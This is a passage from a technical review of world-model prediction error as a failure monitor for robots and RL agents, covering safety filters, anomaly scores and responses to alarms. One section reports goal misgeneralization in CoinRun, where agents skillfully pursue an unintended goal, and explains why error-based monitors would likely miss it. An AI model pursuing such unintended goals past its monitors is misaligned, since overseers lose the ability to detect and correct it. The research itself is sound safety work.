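An agent rewarded for reaching places where its predictions fail may stay in front of a screen of random static forever, because its prediction error there never falls. Curiosity researchers call this the "noisy TV" problem. A monitor that uses the same error would raise an alarm whenever the screen came into view.

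Disagreement among an ensemble of models, measured as the variance of their predictions, can distinguish random noise from unfamiliar inputs. After training on thousands of frames of a screen whose pixels are randomly 0 or 1, every model predicts about 0.5 for each pixel, so the variance is close to 0 even though each model's squared error is 0.25. In an unfamiliar room, three models might predict 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for the same pixel, which gives a variance of about 0.11.

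The models need plenty of data about the noise before they agree on its average. If each model has seen only $n$ independent frames of the screen, its estimate of the average has a variance of about $0.25/n$. After ten frames, the variance between models is still about 0.025, so the screen looks like something they could learn to predict.

A more basic limitation is that the models compute disagreement from only the current input and the action, before the agent acts, so it doesn't depend on what happens next. If a familiar door stops opening, all the models still predict that it will open, so the disagreement stays low while the prediction error is large. Mittag and colleagues note that disagreement often rises when the dynamics change, but that makes sense only once the change has carried the agent into unfamiliar states. The models can also share a mistake, as the reward models trained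 on the same labels did.

Combining the two scores gives four cases:

| | Low disagreement | High disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Low error | Familiar and predictable, or predictable despite a shared gap in the data | Unfamiliar, but the average prediction was about right |
| High error | Noise, a changed environment or a shared mistake | Probably unfamiliar |

The harmless screen and the broken door are both in the bottom left. If the model also predicts the noise variance, dividing the squared error by that variance can distinguish them. For the screen, the result is 0.25/0.25 = 1, which is normal. For the door, if the predicted variance is 0.01 and the error is 1, the result is 1/0.01 = 100.

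But this correction can hide a fault in anything noisy. If the screen breaks and stays black, the squared error is still 0.25 in every frame, and the corrected score is still 1. The fault shows only in the pattern over several frames. PEDM had the same weakness in the correlated-noise test by Nasvytis and colleagues.

### Impossible events with low errors

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about objects by comparing their reactions to possible and impossible events. Violation-of-expectation tests of world models make the same comparison, using prediction error to measure surprise. V-JEPA did well on tests of this kind that used pairs of possible and impossible videos.

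Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, designed a test that separates physical impossibility from other sources of error. They rendered a ball falling toward a platform that was either solid or split by a gap. The ball either stopped at the height of the platform or kept falling, and its movements were the same in both settings. Stopping is physically possible only on the solid platform, and falling further is possible only through the gap. A model could therefore judge the movements correctly only by taking the platform into account.

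V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 frames of each clip and predicted latent states for the other 36. Across 256 versions of the scene, the average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, both over the gap and on the solid platform. The impossible event therefore had an error 0.0069 higher than the possible one over the gap, where the ball stopped in midair, but 0.0067 lower at the platform, where it fell through. The error depended on how the ball moved, perhaps because a sudden stop is harder to predict than a continued fall, and a higher error correctly indicated impossibility only when the impossible event was the stop.

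Hristov and colleagues then chose the best single threshold on 24 separate versions and applied it to the 256. They repeated this with the colors shifted, either throughout the clip or only from the 13th frame onward. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on possible and impossible clips, so guessing would score 50%.

| Platform and colors | Possible clips flagged | Impossible clips missed | Balanced accuracy |
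|---|---|---|---|
| Solid, original | 100% | 45.7% | 27.1% |
| Gap, original | 37.9% | 0.8% | 80.7% |
| Solid, shifted throughout | 100% | 59.4% | 20.3% |
| Gap, shifted throughout | 30.5% | 0.4% | 84.6% |
| Solid, shifted suddenly | 100% | 65.6% | 17.2% |
| Gap, shifted suddenly | 28.5% | 0% | 85.7% |

With the original colors, the overall balanced accuracy was 53.9%, and the threshold flagged about 69% of possible clips. A different threshold wouldn't fix the solid-platform case, because the AUROC there was 0.083, which means the scores separated the two events well but in the wrong order. Someone who tested only the gap would have concluded that the detector worked.

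Two further tests used Physion++, a set of videos of physical interactions such as collisions and toppling dominoes. Hristov and colleagues replaced each 16-frame stretch with copies of a single frame from it. The still versions had a higher average error than the real videos. On average, about 84% of a video's real stretches had an error no higher than that of their still versions. Still video may be unusual for a model trained on movement. The implementation they tested also encodes the whole stretch, including the frames it has to predict, so this result may not carry over to a model that receives only past frames.

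Changing the colors of a whole stretch of frames or darkening it *lowered* the average error. Changing only the last four frames had an effect too small to distinguish from zero.

They also tested three world models that take actions as input: LeWorldModel, DINO-WM and JEPA-WM. Prediction error rose in all three when the researchers gave the model the reverse of the action that had produced the observed outcome, so the models do use the action. But on PushT, a large color change raised the error more than a reversed action did, although both changed the pixels by a similar amount. The increase from the color change was about 16 times the increase from the reversed action for DINO-WM, and about 6 times for JEPA-WM.

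Unfamiliarity doesn't explain all the color effects. PushT has a blue agent and a gray block. When Hristov and colleagues recolored the block, LeWorldModel's error was usually higher for the agent's blue than for an orange that the task never uses. This was true in 233 of 256 episodes when the change affected only the frame the model had to predict. That could be a sensible response if the model uses color to tell the objects apart, but the experiment can't show whether it does.

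V-JEPA 2's latent states do contain some information about what is physically possible. On another set of videos, a simple classifier that used them identified impossible events 58% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The same kind of classifier identified color and brightness changes 98% of the time. A change of hue moved the latent state less in deeper layers. Relative to the differences between videos, the effect fell from 57% in the first layer to 8% in the last. But in the platform test, adding distances between latent states to a statistical model barely improved its predictions of the error. So measuring what a latent state contains is a poor way to find out what the error responds to.

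The platform test covers one simple scene, and V-JEPA 2 received no actions as input. A monitor trained on normal runs of one robot, with a threshold for each stage of the task, could do much better. The results still rule out the broader claim that a large error from a general video model is by itself evidence of a physical impossibility.

### Where surprise does work

LeWorldModel's own tests were more favorable. Maes and colleagues found that error rose clearly after they teleported an object but not significantly after they changed its color. This is consistent with the strong color effects in PushT, since a rise that isn't significant may still be real, and the size of a color effect depends on the colors. Teleportation is also an easier test than the falling ball, because the object's position jumps between frames, whereas the ball's two movements both look normal until one considers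 the platform. Hristov and colleagues didn't try LeWorldModel on the falling-ball test.

Khan (2026), in *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations*, applied LeWorldModel to about 31,000 outdoor frames from an agricultural robot. The tests included jumps in position, reversed video, sudden changes in brightness and swapped colors. Both the original model and an improved version detected these so easily that accuracy no longer distinguished the two models, so Khan compared them by the gap in average error between altered and normal clips. Using depth images during training raised the gap from 0.067 to 0.120 on the same robot, and from 0.035 to 0.099 on a different robot in new surroundings.

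Khan counts a jump in brightness as a violation, while Maes and colleagues consider it a strength when a model is more sensitive to physical changes than to visual ones. Neither choice is right for every robot, because a sudden change in brightness could mean that the camera is failing or only that the robot has driven out of the shade.

Averaging over a whole video can also make error seem a better or worse sign of an impossible event than it is. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked where and when the impossible event becomes visible in each pair of videos and compared the errors only there. In one pair, the impossible video's error was 0.069 higher than the possible video's in the marked region but 0.017 lower overall. In another, the impossible video had the higher overall error only because of errors elsewhere in the picture.

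For one partly trained V-JEPA model, local and global scoring disagreed on 43 of 150 pairs. Local scoring alone was right on 24 of these and global scoring alone on 19. Both were right on 47 pairs and both wrong on 60, so neither reached 50% accuracy. On videos that test whether objects move continuously, local scoring raised another model's accuracy from about 68% to 73% but lowered a third model's from about 80% to 54%. Much of the third model's apparent success had come from errors away from the event.

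This kind of local scoring is useful for testing a model but can't serve as an alarm, because it needs a matching normal video to locate the event. A robot has to choose the region to score some other way, as PATCH does by monitoring only the arm's planned path.

### A predictable world and the wrong goal

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss one kind of failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but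 uses them to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend.

More varied training largely fixed the problem. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

Decoder error would probably not reveal the original agent's goal, though this is an inference from the definitions rather than an experimental result. Prediction error compares $x_{t+1}$ with $D(F(E(x_t), a_t))$, which includes the agent's action but not its goal. In the training levels, an agent whose goal is the coin and one whose goal is to go right can take exactly the same actions, and their errors are then identical. The physics is the same in the new levels, so a jump over the coin is about as predictable as a jump over a crate.

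The coin's position is new, so a decoder that has drawn coins only beside the end wall might leave this one out, which would raise the reconstruction error. But a coin of 5 × 5 pixels covers only 0.6% of a 64 × 64 image, so the average error would hardly change. A more flexible decoder might draw the coin correctly, since both the coin and the background are familiar, and then there would be no error. Prediction error might rise when the coin first scrolls into view, but it would also rise for every new ledge and enemy, because the levels are random.

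The clearest signal would come at the end wall, where the model would predict a coin and a reward of 10 and neither would appear. By then the agent would already have run past the coin. If the world model had been trained on levels with the coin in varied positions, but the policy only on levels with the coin at the end, the model's predictions could all be right and the agent would still miss the coin.

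The closest experiment used a different anomaly score. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let a CoinRun agent ask an expert for its next action when an input looked unusual. They scored both the raw images and the policy's latent features with Deep SVDD, a method that learns to map normal inputs close together and measures how far a new input falls from them. Asking for help improved the agent's results, but neither score worked better than asking equally often at random. When the agent instead asked because its policy was uncertain, it mostly did so at the end wall, after missing the coin.

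To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two networks directly on the new levels to decide when to ask. The network that received the raw images asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The network that received the policy's latent features asked less often with the coin in view (6.1%) than without it (13.4%), and seemed to rely on ledges instead. The coin was therefore detectable in the images, but the policy's features apparently didn't represent it. A world model with an image decoder is more likely to keep the coin in its latent state, though an object this small could still be lost. In that case, only a comparison with the raw image could reveal it.

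## What should an agent do once the alarm sounds?

A large prediction error shows that the model and the world disagree, but usually not why, and the right response depends on the cause. If a camera lens is dirty, a robot may be able to carry on with its other sensors. If a motor has weakened, the sensors are correct, and ignoring them would make things worse. Each common response therefore rests on assumptions that the alarm can't confirm:

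| Response | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Stop | The agent can stop in time, and standing still is safe |
| Hand over to a backup controller | The backup still works in the new conditions |
| Hand over to a person | Someone is available and has time to react |
| Ignore the suspect input | The input is wrong, and the agent can manage without it |
| Correct the input | The unfamiliar part can go without losing anything important |
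| Act more cautiously | Some safe action remains, and the model can identify it |
| Keep learning | The agent can afford mistakes, and the change will last |

### When stopping is unsafe

A robot arm can usually stop where it is. A quadcopter that cuts its motors at a height of 10 meters hits the ground 1.4 seconds later at about 50 km/h. Hovering is safer, but it takes constant corrections that rely on the same sensors and motors that may have caused the alarm. A car can stop, but from 72 km/h it needs about 25 meters of hard braking, and it may end up stopped in a busy lane.

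Engineers therefore plan a backup in advance, which for a quadcopter could be a controlled landing, and ask which states it works from. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) uses a standard definition, in which a state is recoverable if the backup, starting there, avoids every failure and ends somewhere it can stay safe indefinitely. Each step of the backup from a recoverable state leads to another recoverable state, so switching to it is safe if the alarm comes while the state is still recoverable. But a landing controller designed for four working motors may fail with three, in which case fewer states are recoverable than its designers think.

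Handing over to a person takes longer. If a driver needs five seconds to take control, a car at 20 meters per second travels 100 meters in that time. Handing over works better when the machine can wait safely. Domberg and Schildbach give the example of a four-legged inspection robot that damages a joint, limps to a safe place and waits for a mechanic. A rover on another planet has to keep adapting, even if that strains its hardware.

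### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

A safety filter checks each proposed action and substitutes a backup action if the proposal looks dangerous. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built one called UNISafe, which learns its backup policy inside a world model. Let $\ell(z)$ be a safety margin that is negative in a failure state. The value of a state is the worst margin the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible:

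$$V(z) = \max_{\text{policy}} \; \min_{i \ge 0} \; \ell(\hat z_{t+i}).$$

Because $V$ uses a minimum instead of a sum of rewards, many safe steps can't make up for one crash. If $V$ is negative, the agent can no longer avoid failure. The filter therefore allows an action only if the predicted next state's value is above a small threshold.

This fails if the world model predicts a safe outcome for a dangerous action. In one example, a simulated car drove into a forbidden area that was missing from the training data, and the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. UNISafe therefore changes the margin to

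$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon - u)\},$$

where $u$ measures ensemble disagreement about the transition into $z$, and $\kappa$ is a positive scaling constant. When disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$, the margin is negative, so an unfamiliar state counts as a failure just as a crash does. Because $V$ looks ahead, the filter can intervene several steps before the agent reaches such a state.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold $\epsilon$ by conformal calibration on familiar runs, which limits false alarms but not missed changes. In the car simulation, the calibrated filter correctly classified 95% of unsafe states and 93% of safe ones. A threshold that was too loose reduced accuracy far more than one that was too strict. Raising $\epsilon$ by 0.3 cut accuracy on unsafe states to 43%, while lowering it by 0.3 cut accuracy on safe states to 85%.

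UNISafe was also tested on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 attempts failed. A filter that avoided only known failures reduced this to 30%, and UNISafe reduced it to 20%. However, it left 8% of attempts unfinished, compared with 1% for the other filter.

Seo and colleagues tested UNISafe on a real robot arm playing Jenga, in which the player removes blocks from a tower without toppling it. Only 90 of the 720 training runs were failures. The team replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower, and UNISafe prevented more of the collapses than the filter for known failures did.

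UNISafe works only if unfamiliar actions produce disagreement. Yu and colleagues found that these actions can go undetected when the model responds weakly to actions. They penalize the model during training if its predictions barely change with the action in well-covered regions. They tested this on a wheeled robot given random steering commands near an obstacle. With an ensemble-based filter, the robot avoided a collision in 75% of 50 trials, up from 15% without the penalty.

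### Becoming cautious after an error

Disagreement can also miss a change in the world, such as when a familiar door stops opening. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery zone that made a simulated car move 50% faster. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the car crashed.

Their own filter uses latent prediction error, which rose as soon as the car entered the zone. It draws a ball around the predicted next state, with a radius $q_t$ based on recent errors, and assumes the worst state inside it:

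$$\bar V = \min_{\| z - \hat z_{t+1} \| \le q_t} V(z).$$

Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.5, the value falls by 0.2 per unit of distance in the worst direction, and the filter intervenes at 0.15. With a radius of 0.5, the worst value is 0.4, so the action goes ahead. If large errors increase the radius to 2, the worst value is 0.1, and the backup takes over. The radius adjusts so that about one error in five exceeds it, up to a fixed maximum. It starts at that maximum, so the agent is most cautious before it has any evidence.

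Cao and Bansal compared four filters in 480 runs on a real robot arm that tips a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the world model received images that were ten steps old, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best alternative. When the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe also did well, because the action itself was unusual.

These runs replayed recorded actions, so they couldn't show whether the robot would finish its task after an intervention. In a simulation where the robot could react, UNISafe had the fewest failures when the observations no longer matched the model, but it often stalled the robot by flagging one state after another as unfamiliar. Cao and Bansal's filter had the highest success rate under this mismatch, though it also left more attempts unfinished than under normal conditions. The filter's weakness is that the first error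 may already be a collision.

### Ignoring or repairing what the agent sees

If the problem is a bad sensor, the agent may not need to stop. WISER, a method by Zollicoffer and colleagues, uses the KL surprise to decide which sensors to trust. It computes the surprise for each sensor alone, then removes sensors one at a time, starting with the most surprising. It acts on the estimate with the lowest surprise. With seven sensors, this takes 14 estimates instead of the 128 needed to try every combination. Training with randomly missing sensors prepares the world model to work without the removed ones.

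In the driving simulator CARLA, WISER generally scored higher than the alternatives when noise, glare or jitter affected up to five sensors. Delayed images hurt every method. WISER was also the most robust method in Safety Gymnasium, a set of navigation tasks that penalize collisions. These tests were lenient because at least one sensor always worked.

A more serious concern is that WISER favors sensors whose readings match its predictions. If a pedestrian steps into the road and only one camera has a clear view, that camera's readings will match the predictions least, so WISER may discard it. The driving tests used corrupted inputs, so they can't show how often this would happen.

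An agent with only one camera cannot switch to another. In that case, WISER reconstructs each image without using its memory and rejects the image if the reconstruction error is more than five standard deviations above normal. It then acts on the world model's own predictions until an acceptable image arrives. This worked better than the alternatives on a four-lane driving task, but the predictions drift, so the method is best suited to short interruptions or to pulling over.

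Zollicoffer and colleagues also tried other ways to decide which images to reject. With 75% of images corrupted by random (Gaussian) noise, the agent averaged 572 points using a classifier trained to recognize that noise, compared with 242 using surprise. With glare instead, it averaged −578 using the classifier and 100 using surprise. The scores varied widely between runs, but one would expect this pattern from a detector built for one particular fault.

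Sometimes the camera works perfectly and the unfamiliar thing is really there. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions*, found that an unfamiliar box or kettle could make DINO-WM mispredict the whole scene, including the robot's own movements. Their method, ReOI, edits the image before planning:

1. Roll the world model forward with a familiar action sequence and decode the result.
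2. Ask a vision-language model which objects have vanished or warped by the fifth frame.
3. Erase those objects from the real image and fill in the background.
4. Predict the outcome of each candidate plan from the edited image.
5. Paste the objects back into the predicted images at the correct depth, and reject any plan that would hit them.

Step 1 uses a flaw in the decoder's output to detect unfamiliar objects before the agent acts, because an object that fades from an imagined future was probably rare in training. Step 5 matters because an unfamiliar object can still be an obstacle.

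Chen and colleagues tested ReOI on a real arm that moved food around a toy kitchen, with ten trials per method:

| Method | Success | Collision |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, unedited image | 20% | 40% |
| Reject predictions far from the training data | 0% | 10% |
| ReOI | 70% | 10% |

Rejecting unfamiliar predictions was as safe as ReOI but never completed the task. Ten trials give only a rough estimate, though a difference of seven successes is unlikely to be luck. ReOI handles only objects that stay still, so it wouldn't help with a person walking past.

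### Learning while the robot works

None of these methods teaches the agent how to act in the new conditions. In Domberg and Schildbach's system, an unusually large observation or reward error restarts DreamerV3's normal training. The robot keeps working and learns only from data collected after the alarm, since older data may describe physics that no longer applies. Training ends once the errors, the reward and three internal learning measures have settled.

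After one random joint of a simulated walker was weakened, most measures nearly recovered within 10,000 steps, though the walker still tripped occasionally. A simulated four-legged robot with a slowed hind leg walked steadily again after about four minutes on average. In one failed run, the measures never settled and the system ended the attempt, which is itself useful.

On a physical model car, the system had to adapt a policy trained in simulation. The car drove jerkily and crashed before its behavior stabilized after about eight minutes, and it needed around 40,000 steps (over half an hour) to match the reward it had earned in simulation. Later, with socks on its rear wheels, it learned to drive slightly slower. This approach is acceptable for a small car on a test track but would be reckless on a public road. Because the system discards old data, the car may also have to relearn its earlier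 behavior when the socks come off.

In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) looked for a way to adapt without losing normal skills, using a simulated two-legged walker controlled from images. The walker scored above 900 after mild changes in friction or damping, but only about 26 when its torso was three times as heavy and 27 when it was five times as heavy. The change was easy to detect, with an AUROC of at least 0.99.

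Planning penalties didn't help, because they discouraged unusual plans without supplying better ones. Fine-tuning the controller lowered its score under normal conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. A single correction network applied everywhere helped a little with the heavier torsos but lowered the score under normal conditions by 410 points.

Zhao's solution leaves the controller alone and adds a small, separate correction for each known change:

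$$a_t = a_t^{\text{base}} + \Delta a_t^{(c)}.$$

A frozen encoder compares recent images with typical latent states for the normal torso and each heavier one, and picks the closest match, $c$. If that match is the normal torso, the correction is zero. Otherwise, a network trained for that change shifts the action toward those from more successful stretches of experience and away from those from less successful ones. The table shows the average change in score over two sets of 30 seeds:

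| | Normal torso | Three times as heavy | Five times as heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 30 seeds | +4.68 | +5.25 | +5.95 |
| Second 30 seeds | −3.64 | +6.91 | +8.08 |

All four gains with a heavier torso were statistically significant, and neither change with the normal torso was. But the seeds vary only the test episodes of one trained controller, so we don't know whether the method would work as well after another training run. The gains are also tiny, and the corrected walker scored only about 32 to 34, so it still couldn't walk properly. Without a score for a controller trained on the heavier torso, it isn't clear how much of the lost score any correction could recover.

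The method has had few other tests. On a simulated running cheetah, it helped when the torso was five times as heavy but not reliably when it was three times as heavy. On the walker, a correction trained for weakened actuators lowered the score by 17 points, though the drop was only borderline significant. Eight detection methods were also poor at telling one kind of change from another, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.67, so a person has to define the categories.

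Detection is not always easy. The KL surprise barely detected extra damping in a simulated quadruped, whereas a torso three times as heavy makes the walker fail almost completely. Zhao's results show that even near-perfect detection can help very little if the agent has no better action available.

### What a false alarm costs

Mootz and colleagues measured how many safe actions a filter rejects at a given rate of missed hazards. In their simulation, a planner pushed a ball through a maze with a randomly placed block, and the filter braked when it predicted a collision. With missed hazards limited to 2%, a filter that used the planner's latent state rejected 30% of safe actions, compared with 16% for a filter with a separate encoder trained only to predict hazards and braking time.

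The planner's latent state had left out the block. Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one and caused a collision in the other. The first filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair, while the separate encoder's filter got both right in 86% of pairs. The first filter still met the 2% limit overall, but it missed 15% of the hazards caused by the block. A guarantee about the average hazard can therefore hold even when a filter misses many hazards of one kind.

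The extra refusals also caused the planner to reach fewer goals. It reached 72% of reachable goals without a filter, 39% with the first filter and 72% with the separate encoder's filter. The separate encoder's filter also cut the share of runs ending in a collision from 48% to 7%.

How strict should a filter be? Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 proposed actions are hazardous, that each refusal of a safe action wastes one second, and that each missed hazard causes a collision. With the separate encoder's refusal rates, the expected costs per 1,000 actions are:

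| Hazards missed | Safe actions refused | Total if a collision costs 10 s | If it costs 100 s | If it costs 1,000 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 245 | 245 s | 250 s | **295 s** |
| 2% | 159 | 161 s | 179 s | 359 s |
| 10% | 71 | 81 s | **171 s** | 1,071 s |
| 20% | 44 | **64 s** | 244 s | 2,044 s |

The best setting, in bold, gets stricter as collisions get more expensive. Most refusals are mistakes even at a sensible setting, because hazards are rare. At 2%, the filter refuses 159 safe actions and about 10 hazardous ones. (The refusal rates come from random pushes, so a real planner's could differ.)

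The time lost to each response matters as much as the time lost to each collision. If every false alarm summons a person and wastes 60 seconds instead of one, the strictest setting would lose about 14,700 seconds, more than the 10,000 lost to ten collisions at 1,000 seconds each with no filter. A robot can use a sensitive alarm if its first response takes little time, such as slowing down, and if it calls for help only when the error persists.
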